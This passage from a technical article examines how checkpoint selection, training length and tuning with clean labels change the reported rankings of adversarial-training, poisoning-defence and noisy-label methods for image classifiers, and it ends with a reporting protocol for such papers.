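|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the absolute size of weights | 48.6% | 53.0% |
| Penalty on the squared size of weights | 46.4% | 55.2% |
| Cutout (hides a square of each image) | 46.7% | 48.8% |
| Mixup (blends pairs of images) | 46.3% | 49.1% |
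| Extra images labelled by a classifier | 40.2% | 47.1% |

The penalty on squared weights is the worst of the five remedies at the end of training, but at the best epoch it is within 0.1 points of mixup. None of the five beat 46.9% at the end of training, so early stopping with 1,000 validation images did at least as well as any of them.

In the run with extra images, robust error jumped up and down rather than climbing steadily, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points over the last five epochs. Some checkpoints were therefore much better than the mean of 47.1%. The 40.2% figure is a little optimistic because the epoch was picked using the test set. But the jumps are much larger than the test set's sampling error of about half a point, so a developer could probably get most of the benefit by picking the checkpoint with a validation set.

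### What later studies found

Later studies have confirmed robust overfitting and explained more about it, but which attack or defence looks best still depends on the reporting rule. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that robust overfitting is worse when the attacker may make larger changes to the images, and fairly mild when the changes are very small. It lists data augmentation and methods that favour flatter regions of the loss among the proposed remedies.

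*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) examines the test images that a model classified correctly under attack at its best checkpoint but not at its last. The last checkpoint still classified many of these images correctly when they were unaltered. It had kept the general features of the images but lost its safety margin around them, which fits the small improvement in error on unaltered images that Rice and colleagues saw.

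In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), the advantage of a new method, BETA-AT, depends on which checkpoint is reported. BETA-AT gives the attack and the training separate objectives. It performs about as well as earlier methods at the checkpoint chosen with a held-out validation set, but much better at the last checkpoint, because its robust accuracy doesn't decline. Switching to BETA-AT would therefore mainly help a developer who always keeps the last checkpoint.

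Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, compared three optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into weight updates. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs with SGD (the usual choice for adversarial training), AdamW and the newer Muon. The table shows the share of test images that each model still classified correctly under all three types of attack they used.

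| Network | Optimiser | Selected checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (11 million weights) | SGD | 40.4% | 35.1% |
| Small | Muon | 39.3% | 37.8% |
| Small | AdamW | 36.5% | 32.4% |
| Large (193 million weights) | SGD | 36.5% | 33.3% |
| Large | Muon | 39.2% | 11.1% |
| Large | AdamW | 34.7% | 34.6% |

On the small network, SGD leads Muon by 1.1 points at the selected checkpoint and trails it by 2.8 at the last. On the large network, the order of the three optimisers reverses, with Muon first at the selected checkpoint and last at the final one. Muon's final model was still the most accurate of the three on unaltered images, at 86.5%. The tables don't give a spread across seeds, so the 1.1-point difference is weak evidence about the optimisers. Muon's drop to 11.1% is too large to be sampling error, but a single checkpoint doesn't show whether nearby epochs were equally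 bad.

The selected checkpoint isn't quite the peak either, because Yan and colleagues chose it on a small validation subset by robustness to only one of the three attacks. They acknowledge that this may bias the comparison. On ImageNet, the AdamW checkpoint chosen this way withstood all three attacks on 2.5% of images, compared with 6.4% for the last checkpoint. They recommend selecting by validation accuracy under all the attacks that matter, which requires no extra knowledge here because the developer decides in advance which attacks to defend against.

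Adversarial training with a one-step attack, which takes little compute, can also fail suddenly when the network learns to resist that attack but not stronger ones. This failure is called catastrophic overfitting and is separate from robust overfitting. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) finds that robustness disappeared within 100 batches, while everything normally monitored during training hardly changed. In 11 runs where the ordinary weights failed, a running average of the weights failed 6 to 24 epochs later in four runs and didn't fail during training in the other seven. Two researchers could therefore report very different final results from the same run if one kept the ordinary weights and the other kept the average.

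Rice and colleagues point out that a developer can detect catastrophic overfitting by testing a stronger attack on her training images. Robust overfitting doesn't show up on training images, so she needs held-out images to detect it.

### Unequal training budgets

Even when researchers evaluate every method at its final epoch, some methods may train for many more epochs than others. Defences that need more compute often train for fewer epochs, and a poison that has little effect in a short run may succeed in a longer one.

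Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, had to deal with this when they evaluated EPIc, a defence against targeted poisoning. EPIc relies on the observation that the poisoned images that make an attack work come to have unusual gradients during training. After a warm-up period, it repeats these steps every few epochs:

1. Compute an approximate gradient for each training example.
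2. In each class, pick a set of representative examples whose gradients are as close as possible to those of the rest.
3. Assign every example to its nearest representative.
4. Remove any representative that has no other example assigned to it, and continue training on the rest.

The standard benchmark trains for 200 epochs, but several earlier defences were too slow for that, so Yang and colleagues also used a 40-epoch schedule from earlier work. They tested the Gradient Matching attack, which alters 1% of the training images to make the network misclassify one chosen photo. The next table gives the attack's success rate, clean test accuracy and training time on one graphics processor. Spectral signatures and activation clustering detect unusual examples in the network's internal features, while adversarial poisoning creates new poisons during training so that the network learns to resist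 them.

| Defence | 40 epochs: success / accuracy / time | 200 epochs: success / accuracy / time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% / 92.5% / 0:15 | 45% / 95.0% / 1:18 |
| Spectral signatures | 17% / 90.1% / 0:40 | 10% / 93.0% / 3:22 |
| Activation clustering | 9% / 84.2% / 0:31 | 11% / 90.9% / 2:33 |
| Adversarial poisoning (medium setting) | 1% / 90.7% / 2:02 | – |
| EPIc (mildest setting) | 2.7% / 90.9% / 0:22 | 2.3% / 92.5% / 1:50 |

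Without a defence, the attack succeeded almost twice as often in the longer runs. Yang and colleagues therefore warn that a defence that works for 40 epochs may not work for 200. But the two schedules also cut the learning rate at different epochs, so the comparison doesn't show that a shorter run would become more vulnerable if it continued.

The effect on defences was less uniform. Activation clustering did slightly worse in the longer runs, but the attack success rate under spectral signatures fell from 17% to 10%. This reversed the ranking of the two defences, although the one-point difference at 200 epochs could easily be due to chance with about 100 poisoned datasets. More training therefore doesn't necessarily weaken a defence, and one can't predict how adversarial poisoning would have done at 200 epochs. That run would take about 10 hours per dataset, or six weeks for 100 datasets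 on one processor.

With 40 epochs of training for both defences, EPIc is only about 0.2 points more accurate than adversarial poisoning and lets through slightly more attacks. Comparing EPIc's 92.5% accuracy at 200 epochs with adversarial poisoning's 90.7% at 40 gives a larger gap of 1.8 points, but longer training raised accuracy by 2.5 points even without a defence.

It is also fair to compare the methods at equal training time. EPIc needs 1 hour 50 minutes for 200 epochs, and adversarial poisoning needs 2 hours 2 minutes for 40, so a defender with about two hours of computing time could choose between 92.5% and 90.7%. The equal-time comparison is the one she needs to choose a method, while the equal-epoch comparison is better for judging how each method affects training.

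Choosing the length of a run can also be a hidden way of choosing an epoch. Rice and colleagues trained a network with a one-step attack for 50 epochs on a schedule that raises and then lowers the learning rate. Its final robust error was 53.2%, about the same as the best epoch of a 200-epoch run on the usual schedule (53.7%). The short run showed no robust overfitting, but they found that avoiding it required choosing the number of epochs carefully.

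### What each comparison rewards

A final-epoch comparison favours methods that resist late overfitting. This is useful to a defender who can't choose between checkpoints and will keep the last one. But a method can also do well because its accuracy was never high enough to fall far. On the large network in the optimiser study, AdamW had the highest accuracy at the last checkpoint, 34.6%, only because the other two optimisers had declined from higher accuracy earlier in training.

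A peak comparison ranks methods by the best model each run reaches. It shows whether a new method improves on early stopping alone, which is the question Rice and colleagues raised about adversarial training. But it favours methods whose accuracy fluctuates a lot, and it doesn't account for how hard the best epoch is to find.

To choose between methods A and B, a defender needs to subtract the selection loss she expects from each peak. She should choose A if

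$$a_{\max}^{A} - \text{loss}^{A} > a_{\max}^{B} - \text{loss}^{B}.$$

SGD and Muon rank differently on the small network under the two reporting rules because the rules imply different selection losses. If we treat the selected checkpoints as the peaks, SGD is 1.1 points ahead, so it remains the better choice as long as its selection loss exceeds Muon's by less than 1.1 points. With clean validation images, SGD would stay ahead if its loss were as small as the 0.2 points Rice and colleagues measured. A defender who always keeps the last checkpoint loses 5.3 points with SGD and 1.4 with Muon, so she should choose Muon.

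Comparing one method's best epoch with another's last, as happened with TRADES, mixes the effect of the method with the effect of stopping early, so it doesn't answer either question.

Peak accuracy is a cautious measure of an attack but an optimistic measure of a defence, because it assumes that whoever trains the model can pick the best checkpoint. If a poison still does a lot of damage at that checkpoint, it is strong whatever the victim knows. But someone who has only poisoned data may be unable to find that checkpoint, so a defence with a high peak may not help them.

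## Comparing defences with only the data a defender has

To find out which defence would serve a defender best, a researcher has to make every choice, including the choice of epoch, with data the defender would also have. Reporting a last-epoch average avoids choosing an epoch, but the researcher can still use correct labels to set the learning rate, the threshold for discarding suspicious examples or the number of epochs.

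### Clean labels hidden in the settings

The invented falling run described earlier has a last-epoch average of 70% at 200 epochs, but ending it at 60 would have given 82%. A researcher who tunes the run length by comparing these averages using correct labels will choose 60 epochs and report 82%. That is nearly the same result as early stopping with trusted data, even though she never picked a checkpoint. A defender who adopts the method and has to guess the run length may well end up with the 70% model.

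Other settings can have the same effect less visibly. In methods that discard examples with a high loss, a strict threshold excludes most of the wrong labels, so accuracy may never fall during training. But the best threshold depends on the noise rate, so a researcher who tunes it on correct labels is in effect using them to estimate how noisy the data are. The last-epoch average then includes a gain that came from the clean labels.

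Tuning on the test set itself also inflates the reported score, because the winning configuration is chosen partly for its luck. Suppose 50 configurations are equally good and their test scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The best of the 50 will look about 1.1 points better than it is, while the best of five will look about 0.6 points better. A new method tuned over 50 configurations will therefore appear about half a point better than an equally good rival tuned over five. A separate clean validation set removes this bias, but a defender without clean data still can't reproduce the tuning.

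Herde, Lührs and colleagues (2025), in *crowd-hpo*, looked at how 15 earlier studies tuned methods for learning from crowds, where error-prone workers label the examples and the method usually estimates each worker's reliability. Five studies tuned settings systematically, all relying on correct labels. Nine didn't tune systematically, and the information was missing for one. None is listed as tuning on the crowd's noisy labels.

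Using default settings requires no clean data, but like shared settings, they can favour one method over another. On a set of news articles, the method crowd-layer ranked first with default settings and fifth after tuning with correct labels, while MaDL rose from ninth to first.

### Three accuracies on medical images

Ma and colleagues built LNMBench, a benchmark that covers ten robust training methods and ordinary cross-entropy training on seven medical datasets. For each combination, they report peak accuracy, average accuracy over the last five epochs, and accuracy at the checkpoint selected using noisy validation labels, each averaged over three seeds.

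The choice of measure changes which method ranks first on PathMNIST, a set of tissue images in nine classes, with 50% instance-dependent noise. The table shows five of the 11 entries. SCE adds a second term to the cross-entropy loss to make it less sensitive to wrong labels, and JoCoR trains two networks and penalises differences between their predictions.

| Method | Peak accuracy | Selected by noisy validation | Last-five average |
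|---|---|---|---|
| DivideMix | 92.29% | 88.38% | 82.35% |
| Co-teaching | 91.93% | 89.63% | 86.54% |
| SCE | 90.36% | 90.35% | 56.23% |
| JoCoR | 81.33% | 71.05% | 54.49% |
| Ordinary training | 76.63% | 76.34% | 56.54% |

DivideMix has the highest peak, SCE is best with noisy validation, and Co-teaching has the best last-five average. With noisy validation, SCE leads Co-teaching by only 0.7 points, which is too little to trust with three seeds. But SCE drops to eighth of 11 on the last-five average, slightly below ordinary training, and a gap of 34 points can't be chance. SCE is therefore worth considering for a defender who holds out some noisy labels, but a poor choice for one who always keeps the last checkpoint.

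Ma and colleagues base their overall ranking on the last-five average. Co-teaching and DISC, a method that selects and corrects labels, rank highest. Co-teaching had an advantage because it uses the noise rate to decide how many examples to keep, and with simulated noise the researchers could give it the true rate. They acknowledge that a developer would rarely know that rate.

The gap between peak and average has two parts, selection loss and late change, as in the section on single training runs. The next table gives the means over all 11 entries, calculated from the published results.

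| Dataset and noise | Selection loss | Late change |
|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST, 50% instance-dependent noise | 3.7 points | 13.6 points |
| PathMNIST, 90% instance-dependent noise | 10.3 points | −2.0 points |
| Kaggle DR+ (photographs of retinas), real labels | 1.7 points | 1.6 points |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays), real labels | 4.3 points | 2.6 points |

At 50% noise, selecting a checkpoint with noisy validation data recovers most of what a defender would lose by keeping a late one. At 90% noise, the selected checkpoint was worse than the last-five average for seven of the 11 entries, presumably because the true label was no longer the most common one for many images. The choice of checkpoint mattered little at that noise level, though, since no method's peak reached 30%.

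On CheXpert, selection loss is larger than late change. Software extracted the training labels from radiologists' written reports, and the benchmark treats uncertain findings as absent. Radiologists labelled the test images separately, and findings they judged uncertain but likely were counted as present. If the validation labels follow the same rules as the training labels, a model can score better on validation by copying a convention that the test labels don't follow. This could explain part of the selection loss, although Ma and colleagues don't test it.

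A few of the published figures can't be right. For example, on blood-cell images with 50% noise, DivideMix's selected accuracy is 90.46%, which is higher than its peak of 84.99%. Differences of a point or two in these tables are therefore weak evidence, but the large gaps on PathMNIST appear for many methods.

Ma and colleagues argue that peak accuracy and the last-epoch average don't reflect realistic selection because both require the test set. The objection holds for peak accuracy, which uses the test labels to choose the epoch. The last-epoch average uses them only for scoring, as validation-selected accuracy does. The objection therefore applies to the average only if someone also used test results to choose the run length or other settings.

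### When each example has several candidate labels

Selection is harder to define when each training example doesn't have just one label. In partial-label learning, each example comes with a set of candidate labels, one of which is supposed to be correct. A worker who can't tell a wolf from a husky might tick both. *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Partial-Label Learning Algorithms* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that most methods for this problem are tuned on examples with one known correct label, which the problem by definition doesn't provide. The paper's benchmark, PLENCH, covers 27 algorithms and 11 datasets.

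The simplest of its selection criteria is the covering rate, the share of validation examples for which the model's prediction is among the candidates. Suppose each wrong label enters the candidate set with the same probability q. A correct prediction is always covered and a wrong one is covered with probability q, so a model with accuracy a has an expected covering rate of

$$a + (1-a)\,q = q + (1-q)\,a.$$

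This rises with a, so the covering rate ranks models correctly, for the same reason that noisy accuracy does under symmetric noise. If q is 0.3, an accuracy of 80% gives a covering rate of 86%. Human annotators confuse some classes more than others, so q varies and the ranking is no longer guaranteed to be correct.

The second criterion, approximated accuracy, also uses the model's confidence. If the predicted class is a candidate, the model gets credit equal to its probability for that class divided by its total probability for all the candidates. This estimates true accuracy well if the model's probabilities are accurate, but some training losses produce inaccurate probabilities.

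For comparison, Wang and colleagues also used correct validation labels in two ways. For "oracle accuracy", they checked only the last checkpoint of each configuration. For "oracle accuracy with early stopping", they checked every checkpoint, which they suspect is the most common practice in published work.

They tested the criteria on new labels for CIFAR-10. Ten workers each ticked one or more classes per image. One version of the data combines all ten workers' labels. The other keeps only the largest set of labels that any one worker gave, and that set often leaves out the true class. The table shows test accuracy for three algorithms on the combined version.

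| Algorithm | Covering rate | Approximated accuracy | Correct labels, last checkpoint only | Correct labels, any checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRODEN | 85.95% | 85.77% | 85.91% | 86.03% |
| MCL-GCE | 60.57% | 58.26% | 32.31% | 62.26% |
| MCL-MSE | 61.03% | 10.00% | 55.09% | 63.17% |

For MCL-GCE, using ambiguous labels to choose among all checkpoints gave a model 28 points better than using correct labels to choose among only the final ones. PRODEN, an early and fairly simple method, gives almost the same result whichever criterion the developer uses.

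Across the 26 algorithms tested on these images with this network, models selected by covering rate had a mean accuracy 0.9 points below those selected using correct labels with early stopping. On the version where the true class was often missing, the mean difference was 1.6 points and the largest was 5.1. These differences cover the choice of both settings and epoch, so doing without clean labels had a fairly small effect here. Selecting by approximated accuracy was less reliable. For MCL-MSE, it gave a model no better than guessing, while the covering rate gave one with 61% accuracy.

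### When only positive examples have labels

Largely the same team studied positive-unlabelled learning, where a developer has labelled examples of one class and unlabelled data that contains both classes. A bank, for instance, may have a list of confirmed frauds but no list of transactions it knows to be legitimate. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*, report that many methods use a validation set with known negatives, which such a developer doesn't have.

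Their alternative is proxy accuracy, which needs only the share of positives in the population, π. Write TPR for the share of positives that the model classifies correctly and TNR for the share of negatives. If the unlabelled data reflect the whole population, the model calls a share π(1 − TPR) + (1 − π)TNR of them negative. Adding 2π × TPR, which the developer can estimate from her labelled positives, gives

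$$2\pi\,\text{TPR} + \pi(1-\text{TPR}) + (1-\pi)\,\text{TNR} = \pi + \text{accuracy}.$$

The score exceeds the accuracy by the same amount for every model, so it ranks models correctly given enough data. If the developer overestimates π by 0.1, the score rises by 0.2 × TPR, which favours models that classify too many examples as positive.

A second criterion treats all unlabelled examples as negatives and computes the AUC, the probability that the model gives a random positive a higher score than a random negative. This ranks models in the same order as their true AUC and doesn't require π. But AUC ignores the threshold the model uses to separate the classes. On one CIFAR-10 task, selecting by this criterion gave a P3MIX-E model with an AUC of 92.6% and an accuracy of 50.0%. Its other scores are consistent with labelling every image positive.

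On the same task, Holistic-PU reached 81.8% and uPU 82.0% when Wang and colleagues selected models with correct labels. When they used proxy accuracy instead, uPU still reached 80.2%, but Holistic-PU fell to 50.2%, no better than guessing. The other 22 entries in the comparison, which include adjusted versions of some methods, lost between 0.3 and 2.6 points. Most methods can therefore do without clean labels, but a comparison that selects models with clean labels doesn't show that Holistic-PU depends on them.

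The benchmark also revealed an unfair comparison unrelated to validation. Some methods assume that the unlabelled data reflect the whole population, but many experiments take one sample, label some of its positives and remove them from the unlabelled part. If half of the sample is positive and 40% of the positives are labelled, only 37.5% of the unlabelled examples are positive. Wang and colleagues corrected this by adding the labelled positives back whenever the method processes unlabelled data. With proxy accuracy, this raised uPU from 80.2% to 85.9%, a larger gain than correct validation labels would have given.

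### Tuning on the crowd's own labels

Herde and colleagues tested whether noisy labels are good enough for tuning all of a method's settings. They compared 13 methods on 35 datasets, all variants of five sets of human-labelled music, images and text. They tried 50 configurations of each method and scored each one by five-fold cross-validation, which trains on four fifths of the data and validates on the rest, five times. They then trained the chosen configuration with five different starting weights and tested it against correct labels. The number of epochs (5, 30 or 50) was one of the settings, so the noisy labels also determined roughly when training stopped.

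A simple selection criterion treats the workers' majority vote as the true label. Others give more weight to workers whom the method estimates to be reliable, or score how well the method predicts each worker's individual labels. An ensemble criterion ranks the configurations by each of these scores and picks the one with the best average rank.

Tuning with correct labels worked best overall, but Herde and colleagues describe its advantage over the noisy criteria as relatively small. The ensemble was a robust substitute, and even the majority vote was clearly better than default settings. Herde and colleagues also tested the common compromise of tuning an ordinary classifier, with correct labels for both training and validation, and using its settings for every method on that dataset. This did poorly despite using clean data. A likely reason is that settings that work well with correct labels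 allow too much memorisation when the labels are noisy.

The ranking of methods again depended on the criterion. The trace-reg method did badly with default settings and much better when tuned, while union-net-b ranked higher with its defaults. However, three methods (geo-reg-f, coin-net and annot-mix) ranked well under every criterion, and training on the plain majority vote always ranked last. Results that hold under every criterion are more useful to a defender than a narrow win under one.

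### What a small trusted set buys

A defender may be able to pay for some correct labels. How many she needs depends on how far apart the checkpoints are in accuracy and on how often exactly one of them is right. Suppose this happens on a share d of inputs, and the difference in accuracy is Δ. For each random labelled input, the difference in their scores has mean Δ and variance d − Δ², so the expected gap reaches 1.96 standard errors when

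$$n = 1.96^2 \times \frac{d - \Delta^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

At that point, the worse checkpoint has about a 2.5% chance of scoring higher. The values of d in the table are assumptions.

| Difference in accuracy | Inputs on which exactly one checkpoint is right | Random labels needed | Of these, labels that affect the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 points | 40% | 25 | 10 |
| 2 points | 10% | 960 | 96 |
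| 0.5 points | 5% | 7,700 | 380 |

About 25 labels are enough for a defender to avoid a checkpoint whose accuracy has collapsed. To tell apart two checkpoints whose accuracies differ by 2 points, she needs to label about 960 randomly chosen inputs. If she labels only inputs on which their predictions differ, she needs slightly more than 96, because both predictions are wrong on some of them.

By the same calculation, the 2-point comparison under symmetric noise with ten classes takes about 2,000 noisy labels at a 40% noise rate, 4,000 at 60% and 22,500 at 80%. One correct label is therefore as informative as about two noisy labels at 40% noise, four at 60% and 23 at 80%. At 40% noise, a defender who already has 5,000 held-out noisy labels gains little from a few hundred correct ones chosen at random. Correct labels help much more at 80% noise, or when the errors are systematic.

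Kay, Van Horn and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection*, extend the idea of labelling informative inputs from two candidates to hundreds. Their method, CODA, works as follows:

1. Combine all the candidates' predictions on the unlabelled data to get a provisional label for each input.
2. Compare each candidate with the provisional labels to estimate which classes it confuses.
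3. Use these estimates to calculate the probability that each candidate is the best.
4. Ask an expert to label the input that should reduce the uncertainty about the best candidate the most.
5. Update the estimates with the new label and return to step 3.

Kay and colleagues tested CODA on 26 tasks. On over half of them, it needed fewer than 25 labels to find a model within one point of the best, and on over 80% it needed fewer than 100. They report that CODA reduced labelling effort by over 70% compared with the previous best method.

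In 16 of the tasks, the candidates include checkpoints from training runs. Twelve of these involve recognising objects in a new style, such as sketches after training on photographs, with 20 checkpoints from each of ten training methods. Over the first 100 labels, the model CODA preferred was on average 1.0 points less accurate than the best candidate, compared with 2.2 points when the expert labelled random inputs. A defender choosing within a single run might gain more or less than this from CODA, because neighbouring epochs resemble each other more than models from ten different methods do.

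CODA did worse than random labelling on four tasks, three of which included checkpoints. On the worst, a language task, its choices averaged 22 points below the best model, compared with under 4 for random labelling. It had chosen a model that always predicts the same class. Kay and colleagues attribute the two worst failures to unequal class sizes combined with strongly biased models. Robust training on unbalanced data can produce such models, and Ma and colleagues found that some methods had zero accuracy on rare classes. A defender who uses CODA should therefore also label a few dozen random inputs as a check.

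Trusted labels can also be used for training. In a pilot experiment for PLENCH, Wang and colleagues compared tuning on correctly labelled examples with adding those examples to the training data and keeping default settings. Adding them worked better for many algorithms that don't need much tuning. A paper that uses 1,000 correct labels for selection should therefore also report its baseline's results when trained on them, as *Weaker Than You Think* recommended for weak supervision.

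### A reporting protocol

These results suggest what a paper on robust training should report:

1. Full curves. Plot clean test accuracy at every epoch for each method, together with the score used for selection. Readers can then see whether the run ended at a convenient point.
2. All three accuracies. Give the peak, the last-epoch average with its K, and the validation-selected accuracy. On PathMNIST, any one of them alone would have hidden either how good SCE can be or how far it falls.
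3. The selection rule. State the size of the validation set, how its labels became noisy, the score and the patience, and fix all of these before looking at test results. The same rule should choose the settings and the epoch.
4. Every use of clean data. This includes tuning, known noise rates or class shares, and settings copied from papers that tuned on clean data. It also includes less obvious uses. Ma and colleagues generated their instance-dependent noise with a network trained on the clean test images, which is probably harmless but lets some information from the test set into the training labels.
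5. Equal tuning budgets. Give each method, including ordinary training, the same number of configurations, and report how much computing time each one took.
6. Spread across seeds. Repeat the whole procedure, including the validation split and the selection, and report the standard deviation of the final results across repeats.

Equal tuning budgets require the most computation. With 50 configurations and five folds, Herde and colleagues needed 250 training runs for each method on each dataset, or over 100,000 in total. This was feasible because they trained only small networks, some on top of a large, frozen pretrained network. Researchers who train large image networks for 200 epochs could instead try five configurations per method. This would find worse settings, but it would still be fairer than tuning only the new method.

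### Failures it doesn't catch under poisoning

The protocol comes from experiments on imperfect labels and doesn't solve some of the problems that poisoning creates. With availability poisoning, the results depend on when the researcher sets aside the validation data. If she does so before adding the poison, her validation images are clean, and the checkpoint she selects will have far higher accuracy than a defender could get. She should poison the whole pool before splitting it. The reported accuracy will then reflect the damage, though a defender with only poisoned data still can't measure it.

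All three accuracies can look normal after a targeted attack or a backdoor, so a paper also has to report the attack's success rate at the selected checkpoint. To tell a 5% success rate from a 10% one at 1.96 standard errors, a researcher needs about 210 independently poisoned datasets for each defence, and the result applies only to the attacks she tried.

Knowledge of the attack can also enter the comparison through tuning. A researcher who sets a defence's filtering threshold by measuring attack success has used the target or the trigger, which the defender doesn't know. She should choose the threshold without that information, or tune it on one family of attacks and test it on another.

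If a researcher publishes an exact selection rule, attackers also learn which stage of training to design their poison for. To test for this, she would have to try the rule against poisons designed to exploit it, because results for other poisons may overstate how well the rule protects a defender.
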